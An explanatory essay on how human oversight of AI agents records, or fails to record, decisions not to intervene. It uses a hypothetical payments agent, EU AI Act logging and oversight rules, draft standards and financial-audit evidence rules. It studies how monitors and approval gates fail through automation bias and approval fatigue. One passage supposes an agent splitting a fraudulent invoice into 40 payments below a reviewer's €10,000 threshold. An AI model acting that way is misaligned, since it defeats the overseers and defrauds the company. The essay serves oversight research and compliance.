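# Documenting decisions not to intervene in human oversight of AI agents

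## What it means for an overseer not to intervene

Human oversight of an AI system means watching what the system does and stepping in when something should change. It is most needed for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps by taking actions, such as running code or sending payments. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) describes an agent's operation as a loop in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts with its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. The overseer is the person whose job is to watch the agent and who has the power to stop it or change what it does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) includes explicit assignment in its definition of oversight, so a colleague who happens to see the screen is not an overseer. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

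Suppose a company has an agent that sends its suppliers 1,000 payments a week. A separate program, the monitor, checks each payment before it goes out and flags 50 a week, which wait until a reviewer approves them. The other 950 go out without approval, but the same reviewer can watch them on a live feed with a stop button. After four weeks, the reviewer has approved all 200 flagged payments and stopped none of the other 3,800.

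An intervention is any act by the overseer that changes what the agent does, such as rejecting or editing a payment, pausing or stopping the agent, or reversing a transfer. The 200 approvals are not interventions, since each payment went out exactly as the agent had prepared it. The company has therefore had a four-week quiet period, a stretch without any interventions. This is not necessarily good news, because either a careful reviewer or an absent one could have produced it.

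### Doing nothing under four arrangements

The effect of doing nothing depends on how the company has set up the oversight. One option is to require approval before each action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the large agent platforms have converged on this design, in which the agent pauses before a consequential action, presents information to a person, and resumes only on an explicit, recorded decision. A payment then goes through only if the reviewer clicks to approve it, so a reviewer who does nothing blocks it.

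*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) calls a person a gate if the process cannot produce its output without them, and a switch if the process runs by default and they can only redirect it. The paper places the divide between levels 5 and 6 of a ten-level scale of automation that goes back to the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, the human has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer carries it out. An unanswered request therefore stops the action at level 5 but lets it through at level 6, although the scale treats the change as one more small step towards autonomy.

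When oversight relies on response to alerts, the agent's actions go ahead without waiting for the overseer, who steps in only after an automatic signal that something needs a person's attention. The payments company would have this arrangement if its monitor sent the reviewer a message about the 50 unusual payments and released them regardless. The reviewer could then do nothing by leaving the message unopened, or by opening it and closing it again. Management theorists have long called this management by exception. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) quotes Frederick Taylor's 1911 advice that a manager should receive only condensed reports with the exceptions already marked.

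In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred "management by consent", in which the automation cannot act until the pilot agrees, most often citing control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards "management by exception", in which the automation acts unless the pilot intervenes, under high time pressure and high workload.

The reviewer continuously watches the 950 unflagged payments scroll past in a feed, with a stop button available. Letting a payment pass requires no action, so nothing in the payment system changes when the reviewer looks at one and is satisfied with it.

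When an overseer reviews payments afterwards, the money has already gone, and not intervening means reading last week's log and changing nothing, or not reading it. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed a real case for three months. Eight tutors on a university statistics course read anonymised conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students, and wrote feedback on at least five conversations a week. The project used that feedback to update the assistant only once, so for most of the term, marking a bad answer had the same effect on what students saw as letting it pass. This kind of review is distinct because the reviewer can no longer prevent the action, not because time has passed, as Baum and Laux point out. If the company held each day's payments until somebody had checked the batch, the reviewer could still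 stop a bad one, even late in the evening.

The payments reviewer is a gate for 50 payments a week and a switch for 950. The 50 may not get better oversight, even though a person has to act on each one, because according to Faas and colleagues, a gate that people pass as a matter of routine "supplies no oversight at all".

### The states behind a silent log

For example, a payment goes to a supplier whose bank account number changed two days earlier. The supplier may have moved to another bank, or a fraudster may have sent the change request. The log records only "sent, no intervention," but several quite different things could have happened on the reviewer's side.

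The reviewer may have noticed the new number, found the supplier's signed letter on file and let the payment go through. Everyone who reads the log hopes this is what happened.

The reviewer may also have looked and missed the fault. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) produced this state in a laboratory by having 36 people complete short Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that still passed the automatic checks. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 cases they did at least one check beyond the compulsory one, but often not one that would expose the defect. In one task, the code was meant to keep a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting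 them. A test with a cancelled charge would not expose that, but a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero. In five cases, participants produced the revealing result but failed to see what it meant. The overall rate cannot be applied to payments, because the researchers planted the defects and the share that people fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. The confidence is the more worrying finding, because a reviewer in this state would sign a statement that the payment was fine and believe it.

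The third possibility is that nobody looked. Two terms are often used here. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny that follows many similar requests for approval. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe users who approve so many prompts that they stop paying close attention to them. Unlike approval fatigue, automation bias can affect the first payment an overseer reviews in the morning. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent Claude Code accept 93% of permission prompts, which is consistent with both fatigue and an agent that mostly makes reasonable requests.

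Overseers can skip a check deliberately or by accident. Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Some knowingly skipped checks because the task was unimportant or the system had done well so far. Others realised they had skipped one only when something went wrong. For example, one user found that an article cited by the AI did not exist.

A reviewer may also see the fault and be unable to act on it. The stop button might halt all payments when only one is suspect, or a manager might have ordered the queue cleared by noon. In a similar case, the reviewer sees something odd and is still making up their mind. Dekker and Woods write that an overseer who steps in early has little evidence to justify it, while one who waits for evidence has to take over a situation that is already getting worse. They cite a 1976 report on steel plants with newly automated process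 control. Supervisors there had noticed the anomalies and had the authority to act, but they could not tell how a manual correction would interact with the automatic one, and they frequently left anomalies to escalate.

Finally, a request may expire unanswered, and the system's designers choose what happens then. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the documentation for Claude Code, describes a mode in which a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place. If the server returns no verdict, for example because the check timed out, Claude Code denies the action. Systems with human reviewers also need a default. If the payments system refuses whatever the reviewer leaves unanswered, 200 approvals imply that the reviewer clicked "approve" 200 times. If it releases unanswered requests after an hour and logs them as approved, the reviewer may never have answered some of the 200.

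### Deciding not to act, and not acting

Only some of these states involve a decision. Gaube and colleagues model oversight as a loop in which the overseer monitors, assesses the risk, decides, and then intervenes or does nothing. In this model, doing nothing can result from a decision, but an overseer who never reached the deciding step has also done nothing, without having decided to.

An overseer decides not to intervene only if they know they could intervene at that moment, have information that bears on whether to do so, and judge that the action may go ahead. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four related conditions for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access (roughly, knowing enough about the system and the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. These conditions concern what a person is in a position to do, so a reviewer could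 meet all four and still let a payment through without reading it.

By this test, the reviewer who studied the changed account number and misread it made a decision, but a mistaken one. The reviewer who never looked at the payment made no decision about it, and neither did the reviewer who could not have stopped it, though that reviewer may have judged it correctly.

The information requirement is harder to apply, because a prompt can leave out what the user would be approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that asks permission to run a setup script. The request looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. A user who knows only the script's name has decided very little about what will happen to their files.

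The number of clicks therefore doesn't show how many decisions an overseer made. An overseer at a gate can click 200 times without exercising any judgment, while one who reads each line of the feed and is satisfied each time makes hundreds of decisions and leaves no trace. Baum and Laux consider whether this second overseer contributes anything, given that the payments would have gone out identically without them. They answer that watchful non-intervention makes no causal difference to the individual output, but does change what would have happened had the output been defective, because the overseer would have prevented it. This seems right, and it also shows why the contribution is so hard to document, since it consists in what the overseer would have done about a fault that, in the good case, never existed.

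### Two hard cases

A user of a coding agent grows tired of permission prompts, switches on automatic approval for the rest of the session, and goes to lunch while the agent takes 300 actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counts 80 cases of users switching on automatic approval among its 290 reports, and explains that they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

The user decided to switch the setting on knowing the alternative, having some experience of the agent, and judging the convenience worth the risk. That was a single decision about the session, made before any of the 300 actions came up, so it does not count as a decision about each action. In the terms of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), the user has gone from being an approver to being an observer, with activity logs and an emergency off switch.

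Advance decisions are not inherently inferior. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), based on interviews with 17 developers, identifies control in advance as one of four kinds of oversight work they did, alongside planning with the agent, monitoring it live and reviewing its work afterwards. The value of an advance decision depends on how much it settles. Claude Code has a narrower mode that approves file edits and some common file commands inside the working folder. A user who picks it has thought about which actions may pass, while one who gives blanket approval has hardly distinguished between actions.

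It is harder to tell whether a user has decided not to review an agent's actions when that is the default. In recent versions of Claude Code, interactive terminal and code-editor sessions start by default in the mode where a second AI model reviews the actions, and the user sees a notice the first time. A user who read the notice and continued has arguably made a decision, while one who dismissed it unread has not, but the company's records for the two sessions could be identical.

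The other hard case is easier to defend. The payments reviewer, facing 950 unflagged payments a week, chooses to watch only those above €10,000 and lets the rest go through. This choice has all three elements, because the reviewer knows that the stop button also works on small payments, knows roughly what those payments look like, and judges that a mistake in one of them would cost little. It may well be the best use of the reviewer's attention.

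A reviewer who checks only payments of €10,000 or more is still deciding where to look. They have judged each large payment that passes, but for smaller ones they have judged only that payments of that size aren't worth individual attention. That judgment can fail in ways the reviewer never considered. For example, the agent could split one fraudulent invoice into 40 payments of €900, all below the threshold. Recording "no intervention" for each of them would be true, but it would suggest that someone had examined them. Recording "below €10,000, not watched" would be more honest, but the reviewer could do so only if they had consciously chosen not to watch those payments, and a tired reviewer can drift into the same habit without choosing it.

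The company then has to decide what to write down and when. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a practitioners' discussion on a European Union web forum, Royce Priem argues that what the person saw and whether they could still have intervened are facts that exist only at that moment, so later paperwork cannot recover them. The company also has to consider what the record proves. If the reviewer had added "checked, no concerns" to all 4,000 payments, an auditor would still need some reason to believe that the reviewer would have written something different for a bad payment.

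## What AI law and draft standards require to be recorded

The European Union's AI Act specifies what AI systems must log, what overseers must be able to do, and what records organisations using the systems must keep, but none of these rules requires anyone to record a decision not to intervene. The closest rule applies to systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily features, and requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

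The rules cover only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Some are products, or safety components of products, that already need outside safety checks, such as lifts and medical devices. The others serve purposes in eight listed areas, including employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. An agent that pays suppliers' invoices probably falls outside all of these, even with a human reviewer. Human involvement does not affect the classification because it does not change what the system is for, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). A second agent that filtered the company's job applications would most likely be high-risk even if a recruiter approved every rejection. The payments agent can still serve as a test case if we suppose that the Act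 classifies it as high-risk.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them through the AI Omnibus, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The new dates, also listed in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, are 2 December 2027 for the eight listed areas and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Lawmakers cited late technical standards as one reason for the delay. They amended many articles of the Act but did not change Articles 12, 14 and 26, the three that matter most here.

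### Logging, oversight and the deployer's duties

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, monitoring it after it goes on sale, and helping the deployer (the organisation using the system) keep watch on its operation. The article states these purposes but does not specify which events to log. A payment leaving the company's account is clearly an event, but it is unclear whether a reviewer checking the payment and being satisfied with it also counts as one.

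Article 12 can be read more broadly. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI systems share, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check what. The paper proposes that logs also record oversight checkpoints, transfers of authority and who owned the final decision. Its examples are an invented hiring process and *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case about wrong information from an airline's chatbot. Such examples can show that this kind of log would be useful, but not that Article 12 requires it. A company that logged only system events could reasonably argue that it had complied.

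*Article 14* requires that the system reach the deployer in a form that lets overseers understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, stop the system, decide in any particular situation not to use it, and "disregard, override or reverse" its output. The payments reviewer has at least some of these abilities, since they can reject a flagged payment and press the stop button. However, these abilities leave no trace unless the reviewer uses them. The article mentions the decision to depart from the system's output but not the decision to let it stand, and it doesn't require anyone to record either.

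*Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system according to its instructions for use and keep its automatically generated logs for at least six months, to the extent they control them. This duty covers only what the system produces, so if the payments system logs "sent, no intervention", the company must keep that entry but need not add to it. For financial institutions subject to EU governance rules, complying with those rules counts as monitoring, and they keep the logs with their other regulatory documents.

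A company that deploys an AI system could still have an indirect duty to record inaction. Article 14 lets the provider, the company that supplies the system under its own name, specify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, and Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions for use. If those instructions required reviewers to enter a reason for every approval, the deployer would have to make sure that they did. Few providers are likely to write such instructions, because they would make the product more tiresome to use.

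The Omnibus puts the AI Office, a regulator within the Commission, in sole charge of many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. During an inspection, the office's officials may ask staff for oral or written explanations and record the answers. The office has five years to act on an infringement, while deployers must keep their logs for at least six months. A company that both builds and uses such an agent could therefore have to explain a four-year-old approval from the reviewer's memory alone.

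Practical advice to deployers tends to have the same gap as the law. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns companies that an organisation chart does not prove oversight. It lists as evidence the named reviewer, that person's authority, the trigger for intervening, the escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. This advice is sensible, but a company that followed it fully would still have little evidence of oversight from four weeks in which the system appeared to behave normally.

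### Two people for a biometric match

Remote biometric identification means recognizing people, usually at a distance, by comparing data such as a camera image of a face with a database. Article 14 forbids deployers to act on a match from such a system unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Article 12 requires the logs to record at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who took part in verifying the result.

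Confirming a match is similar to approving a flagged payment, so in this one area the Act requires evidence of an approval, at least the names of the people who gave it.

The minimum list includes the names of the people who checked a match, but not what each person looked at, how long they took, or what they concluded. If nobody acted on a match, the two names beside it could mean that both people rejected it, or that both confirmed it and the operator had other reasons not to act. The names also would not show whether the checks were separate. A second verifier who can see that a colleague has already clicked "confirm" may add very little, and the log could look the same.

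The two-person rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum uses where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate. These are some of the uses in which a false match could do the most damage. When investigators search recorded material rather than a live feed, Article 26 requires them to document each use of the system in the police file, but the entry could omit how carefully anyone checked the result.

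### The draft standards

Technical standards could require records that the Act does not. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, companies whose products conform to it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, so providers have a strong reason to follow it. The relevant European standards are still drafts.

CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* covers logging in its first part, prEN 18229-1. CEN, a European standards body, submitted the draft to its national members for comment in May 2026 and lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date. The draft's definition of an event is promising for documenting inaction. It defines an event as a change of states or circumstances, and a note adds that this includes an expected change that does not occur. If an answer to each flagged payment is expected within an hour and none arrives, the missing answer would be an event.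 The 950 unflagged payments are harder to fit under this definition, because nobody expects the reviewer to act on any particular one.

Something can meet the definition without being logged, however. The draft's examples of events are changes in things like sensor readings, accuracy, security status and data quality, and none concerns what an overseer did. Its note on traceability under Article 12 describes reconstructing how the system was functioning, so that an authority or provider can verify that the system stayed within its intended purpose. The contents list has a heading for the people involved in review, but only in the part about remote biometric identification.

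The draft goes beyond the six-month minimum in one respect. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, logs must be kept until someone can identify the harm. This requirement might not apply to the payments company either, because the draft defines harm as injury to health or interference with fundamental rights, and counts property damage only when it can lead to one of those.

Human oversight has its own draft standard, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards institute, published it as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August 2026 and took public comments until 7 October. The contents list divides oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. It has no heading for approval before each action, which is how the company handles its 50 flagged payments. The closest is a clause in the biometric part on preventing "unreviewed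 identification outputs". The list has headings for the functions to disregard, override and reverse an output, but none for accepting one. The biometric part has a heading for documentation requirements, alongside others on the reviewers' independence and competence.

The contents list shows only that the drafters treat overriding as a separate function and do not visibly do the same for letting something pass. The headings don't show what each clause requires. The clause on alert-triggered intervention could well require a record of every alert that a person dismissed, and the clause on retrospective review could require a note of what the person examined.

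The international counterpart is ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging. National standards bodies voted on the draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), between 18 November 2025 and 10 February 2026, and a standards project now lists it at the final draft stage. ISO/IEC's public listing summarizes the contents only in an abstract, which describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events. The European draft prEN 18229-1 incorporates content from ISO/IEC 24970 into its own requirements. If the international standard includes a rule about logging what overseers do, that rule could therefore also apply under the European standard.

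Few of the people who will have to follow these standards can easily read them. DIN charges at least €105.20 for part 3 alone. In November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of the standards more transparent, as announced in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Commission could also settle some of the uncertainty itself, since the amended Act requires it to write guidelines on several articles, including 12, 14 and 26.

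### Recording the proposed and the final action

The clearest official request for a record of agreement comes from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025). Its non-binding guide to human oversight, dated 10 December 2025, recommends that the system record both the action it proposed or carried out and the action the responsible person finally took.

In one of the guide's examples, a system proposes an amount of public aid for a family, and an official validates or changes it. If the system proposes €600 and the official grants €600, a log of only overrides would contain nothing about this family. If the log records both the proposal and the official's decision, an auditor can find and count cases where the official agreed.

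After four weeks, the payments company would have 200 such pairs, and the two halves of each would match. An auditor could see that the reviewer always agreed with the agent and compare that agreement rate with those of other reviewers or earlier months. But the auditor could not tell from the pairs whether the reviewer had opened the invoices.

For the other 3,800 payments, the reviewer took no final action, so the system must either leave the second entry empty or copy the first into it. Copying would be worse because it would credit the reviewer with a decision about payments that may have gone out while they were on the phone. AESIA applies the two-action rule to both advance approval and oversight after the fact, but doesn't address this problem. It recommends advance approval for high-risk uses, even at high volume. Advance approval would fill in the second entry every time, but the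 payments reviewer would have to answer 1,000 requests a week and could tire of them.

### When approval counts as human involvement

European data protection law has dealt with nominal approval for longer. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as refusing them a loan. A bank might try to avoid the restriction by having an employee click "approve" on each refusal. The EU's data protection authorities rejected this in guidelines from 2018. They require meaningful involvement by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. They also expect the organisation's impact assessment to record how far people are involved and at what stage.

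The UK Information Commissioner's Office warned in its 2020 guidance on AI that decisions may legally count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs. The office also advised organisations to analyse how often and why reviewers accept or reject the system's proposals. A reviewer who never rejects a proposal does not break a rule by that alone, but the organisation then needs other evidence that the reviews were genuine.

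The burden of proof can be decisive. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's deactivation of several drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its employees had been involved in the decisions. The court did not require the drivers to disprove this, and held that Uber had not shown the employees' role to be much more than symbolic.

Regulators thus rely largely on circumstantial evidence: the reviewer's competence, the information they had, their power to decide otherwise and some sign that they used it. Article 22 would cover few supplier payments, since most suppliers are companies. Where it did apply, the payments company would struggle to show that its reviewer had used that power, because it has 200 approvals and no example of the reviewer disagreeing with the agent.

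Singapore has gone further than the EU in writing guidance specifically for agents. Articles 12, 14 and 26 of the AI Act do not mention them, and the Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the bodies that certify AI systems. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, first published by its Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026, recommends that organisations decide which agent actions need human approval, such as those that are hard to reverse, and regularly audit whether human oversight still works. It also warns about automation bias and alert fatigue. A payments company that followed this guidance would have to investigate its unbroken run of approvals, whereas one that read only the three EU articles could store the logs without investigating. The framework is voluntary, so the company could not be fined for ignoring it.

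### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes methods for auditing whether oversight works, ranging from checklists to experiments.

A checklist turns Article 14 into items that an auditor can tick off, such as whether the system has a stop button, whether the overseer has been told about automation bias, and whether the overseer has been trained on the system's limitations. The payments company could complete such a list in an afternoon and truthfully answer yes to every item, even if the reviewer approved all 200 payments without reading them.

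In an experiment, overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers measure whether they detect faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. This comes much closer to the purpose of Article 14, preventing or reducing harm. It would also let the company estimate its reviewer's hit rate, the share of faulty actions the reviewer catches. Official guidance already leaves some room for such tests. AESIA suggests a "forced error" mode that produces deliberate mistakes in a test environment, and prEN 18229-3 has a heading on testing for automation bias.

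The main objection to experiments is their cost. Langer and colleagues point out that experiments need specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, that results from one setting may not apply in another, and that nobody knows how often to repeat them after a system update or a change of staff. Small businesses might give up on AI rather than pay. Some requirements also lack an agreed right answer. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once, so researchers cannot simply count the unfair outputs an overseer missed. This problem is much less serious for payments, where everyone would agree that a fraudster's account number is an error.

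Without concrete standards, according to the paper, virtually any arrangement could pass as compliant, particularly if auditors accept justifications that companies construct afterwards. A company that has not intervened for some time can easily construct one by presenting the absence of interventions as evidence that the agent needed none.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist does not give a clear enough result. An unclear checklist is probably the wrong trigger for testing an overseer who never intervenes. The payments company's checklist would have every box ticked, so no experiment would follow. A long run of approvals with no rejections would be a better reason to test the reviewer, and an inspector could spot one immediately in paired records of the kind AESIA recommends.

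## How auditors judge a review that found nothing

Financial auditors constantly have to decide how much weight to give a check that found nothing. They often rely on negative evidence, which means treating the absence of an expected sign as evidence that something did not happen. If no customers have complained about their bills, an auditor might conclude that the bills are correct. That conclusion is only as reliable as the assumption that a customer with a wrong bill would have complained.

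### Letters to customers

Suppose a company's accounts show that a customer owes it $20,000. The auditor can write to the customer to check. A positive confirmation request asks the customer to reply whether or not the figure is right, so if no reply comes, the auditor knows that evidence is missing. A negative confirmation request asks for a reply only if the figure is wrong, so the auditor treats silence as evidence that it is right.

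US auditors have had to seek confirmation of customers' debts since 1939, when the profession responded to the McKesson & Robbins fraud. The company had reported false inventories and customer debts, and its auditors, who relied on other checks, had missed them. Until recently, the rules let auditors use negative requests, which ask customers to reply only if they disagree with the stated balance. Auditors could use them when the risk of error was low, the balances were small and numerous, and they had no reason to think customers would ignore the requests. The last condition was easy to meet because auditors needed no evidence that anyone had opened the letters.

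The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US-listed companies, has since tightened the rules. It gave its reasons in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on the Auditor's Use of Confirmation* (2023). A customer who doesn't answer a negative request may have read it and agreed, but may also have never received it, never opened it, or not cared. A customer who owes $20,000 and reads that the company has recorded only $18,000 has little incentive to reply. Many banks and other companies also tell customers not to answer unsolicited messages about their accounts, so some of the most careful customers may not reply.

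The PCAOB's *AS 2310*, which applies to audits of fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2025, states that negative requests alone do not provide sufficient evidence. Erica Williams, the board's chair when it adopted the standard, said it no longer made sense for auditors to mail a request and "assume the information in question is accurate if they hear nothing back" (Thomson Reuters, *PCAOB Modernizes Audit Standard for Confirmation*). Auditors must now re-evaluate the customer debts they used to confirm this way (Gadzhieva, 2026, *Confirmation Letter Current PCAOB and GAAS Requirements*).

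Negative requests can still supplement other evidence. The standard's examples include populations of many small, similar items and cases where the auditor has a reasonable basis for expecting few errors.

The payments company's live feed works like a negative request, because the reviewer responds only if something looks wrong. Most of the 950 weekly payments on it may well be small and similar. If so, by the logic of AS 2310, the reviewer's silence could supplement other evidence, such as a comparison of payments with signed supplier contracts, but the company could not rely on it alone.

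The 50 flagged payments are more like positive requests, since each needs an answer. However, the agent has already filled in the amount and the account number, so the reviewer only has to agree. The PCAOB warns that a customer can agree to a pre-filled figure without checking it against their own records. Auditors can avoid this with a blank form, which asks the customer to supply the figure. This may produce more reliable evidence, but fewer customers may reply because the form takes more effort. The payments company could do the same by hiding the account number and having the reviewer enter it from the supplier's contract. A reviewer who never opened the contract would then struggle to approve the payment, though each approval would take longer.

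When a positive request goes unanswered, AS 2310 also requires the auditor to follow up and, if there is still no answer, to look for other evidence, such as the customer's later payments or shipping documents. A reply given only by telephone counts as no reply. A payments system does the opposite if it releases unanswered requests after an hour and logs them as approved.

### What a manager's signature shows

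Auditors face a similar problem with a company's own checks. *Perspectives on Management Review Controls* (Fogarty, Beasley and Prawitt, 2020) defines a management review control as a review of aggregated financial information or estimates, by people who know the subject, to detect misstatements. For example, a manager might read and sign a monthly report that compares freight costs with the budget. In most months there is nothing to correct, and the signature looks the same whether the manager spent an hour on the report or ten seconds.

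In October 2013 the PCAOB's staff issued an alert about audits of internal controls, including these reviews, because inspectors kept finding faults in those audits. The Center for Audit Quality's *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2013 Audit Cycle* summarises the alert's guidance on what auditors should examine.

The auditor has to find out what the manager expected to see. If the company shipped about as much as last month, when freight cost €400,000, the manager has reason to expect a similar figure, and €520,000 will stand out. A manager with no expectation could find almost any figure plausible.

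The auditor also looks at how large a difference must be before the manager investigates it. According to a guide by the accounting firm BDO, a company can set this threshold as an amount, a percentage or both, along with qualitative factors. If the manager ignores differences below €50,000, the review will not catch a €30,000 error, however carefully the manager reads.

The report's level of detail affects what the manager can notice. A report with one total for all of Europe could hide an overpayment of €60,000 in Spain behind an equal underpayment in Poland. The manager must also be competent to spot a problem and have the authority to pursue it.

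Finally, the auditor examines how the manager resolved any significant differences. If the manager asked why freight cost €120,000 more than expected and the shipping department blamed a fuel surcharge, the auditor would want to know whether the manager checked the carrier's invoices or just accepted the explanation. If the report comes from a computer system, the auditor must also test the report, because even a careful manager can reach the wrong conclusion from incomplete data.

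An auditor can answer almost none of these questions from a signature. According to the Center for Audit Quality's summary, checking that someone signed off a review provides "little or no evidence by itself" that the review works. A manager can sign a report without reading it. Inquiry alone is not sufficient either, according to the same summary, so the auditor can't settle the matter just by asking the manager.

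Auditors are also not allowed to conclude that a control is effective just because their other tests found no misstatements. They have to test the control directly. Suppose an auditor checked all 4,000 of the agent's payments and found every one correct. That would be evidence that the agent is reliable, but it would be very little evidence that the reviewer is effective, because the reviewer had no faulty payment to catch.

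### Whether an outsider could reconstruct the work

Auditors have to document their own work too, and many of their procedures also find nothing wrong. The PCAOB's *AS 1215* requires their records to let an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit understand what procedures the team performed, when, how extensively and with what results. The records must also show who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. The international standard, ISA 230, and its Australian version, the AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 230 Audit Documentation* (2021), set much the same requirement for what an experienced auditor must be able to understand.

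The outsider in this test knows auditing and has studied the company's industry, so the file needn't explain the basics. The file also doesn't always need a separate entry for each item. An auditor who inspected every check over $10,000 in October can record that rule and identify the set of checks. An auditor who took a systematic sample of every 40th invoice can record the source, the starting invoice and the interval.

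A payments reviewer who deliberately checks only unflagged payments above €10,000 could record that rule in one dated line instead of making a separate entry for each payment. The company would still need evidence that the reviewer followed the rule.

AS 1215 also requires auditors to keep significant information that contradicts their final conclusions. If the reviewer had doubts about a supplier's new bank account and a colleague thought the payment should wait, a record meeting this standard would include the doubts, the disagreement and how they resolved it. A file containing only reasons for approval would make the decision look easier than it was.

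The standard limits later changes to the audit file. Auditors must assemble the file within 14 days of releasing their report. After that, they may add documents but not remove any, and each addition needs a date, the name of the person who prepared it and a reason. If a gap later suggests that the team skipped a procedure, the team can't prove otherwise with an oral explanation alone, though it may use one to clarify written evidence. Under this rule, the payments reviewer's memory of a four-year-old approval would not be enough. Auditors must keep their files for seven years, while the AI Act requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months.

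The audit rules come closest to a duty to justify inaction when an auditor leaves out a required procedure. Under ISA 230, an auditor who departs from a relevant requirement in exceptional circumstances must document the reasons and how the alternative procedures achieved the requirement's aim. AS 2310 is more specific. An auditor who decides that getting evidence of customers' debts directly from the customers is not feasible, for instance because they did not reply in previous years, must document that decision and obtain the evidence indirectly. If the debts pose a significant risk, the auditor must also tell the audit committee, the part of the company's board that oversees the audit. Between 1942 and the early 1970s, US auditors also had to disclose in their published reports when they had not confirmed customers' debts.

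These duties apply only when a rule calls for a particular action. An auditor does not have to explain every procedure they could have performed but didn't. The payments company could borrow this approach by requiring the reviewer to call the supplier whenever an account number changes. The reviewer would then have to give a written reason for approving such a payment without a call, but not for approving a routine one. The company would have to decide in advance what it expects the reviewer to do, which is harder than adding a comment box to every payment.

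### The 200 approvals as an auditor would see them

Unlike a typical management review, the payments review shows the reviewer individual payments rather than totals, but the auditor's questions still apply. The log might contain each flagged payment's details, the reason for the flag, the reviewer's login and the time of approval.

| Auditor's question | What the approval log shows |
|---|---|
| Which payments went through review, and when? | All 200, with the time of each approval |
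| Who approved them? | The login, which is good evidence if nobody shares it |
| What did the reviewer expect to see? | Nothing |
| What would have made the reviewer reject a payment? | Nothing, since there are no rejections |
| How closely did the reviewer look? | The time between clicks, which is weak evidence |
| Was the reviewer competent and free to refuse? | Nothing, though training records and job descriptions may help |
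| How did the reviewer resolve the concern behind each flag? | The flag and the approval, but nothing in between |
| Did the monitor flag the right payments? | Nothing about faulty payments that it missed |

The reviewer's threshold is especially hard to work out when there are no rejections. If the reviewer had rejected 12 payments, an auditor could compare them with the 188 approvals and might find that the reviewer turned down every new account without a signed letter. With 200 approvals, the auditor can't tell from the approvals whether the reviewer required a letter and always found one or required nothing.

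The missing explanations are a bigger problem, because the monitor did find something unusual in each flagged payment, such as a changed account number or an invoice twice the normal size. In the terms of the 2013 alert, the company has 200 differences that somebody should have investigated or had a reason to dismiss. The log records that the payments went out but not why the unusual features turned out to be harmless.

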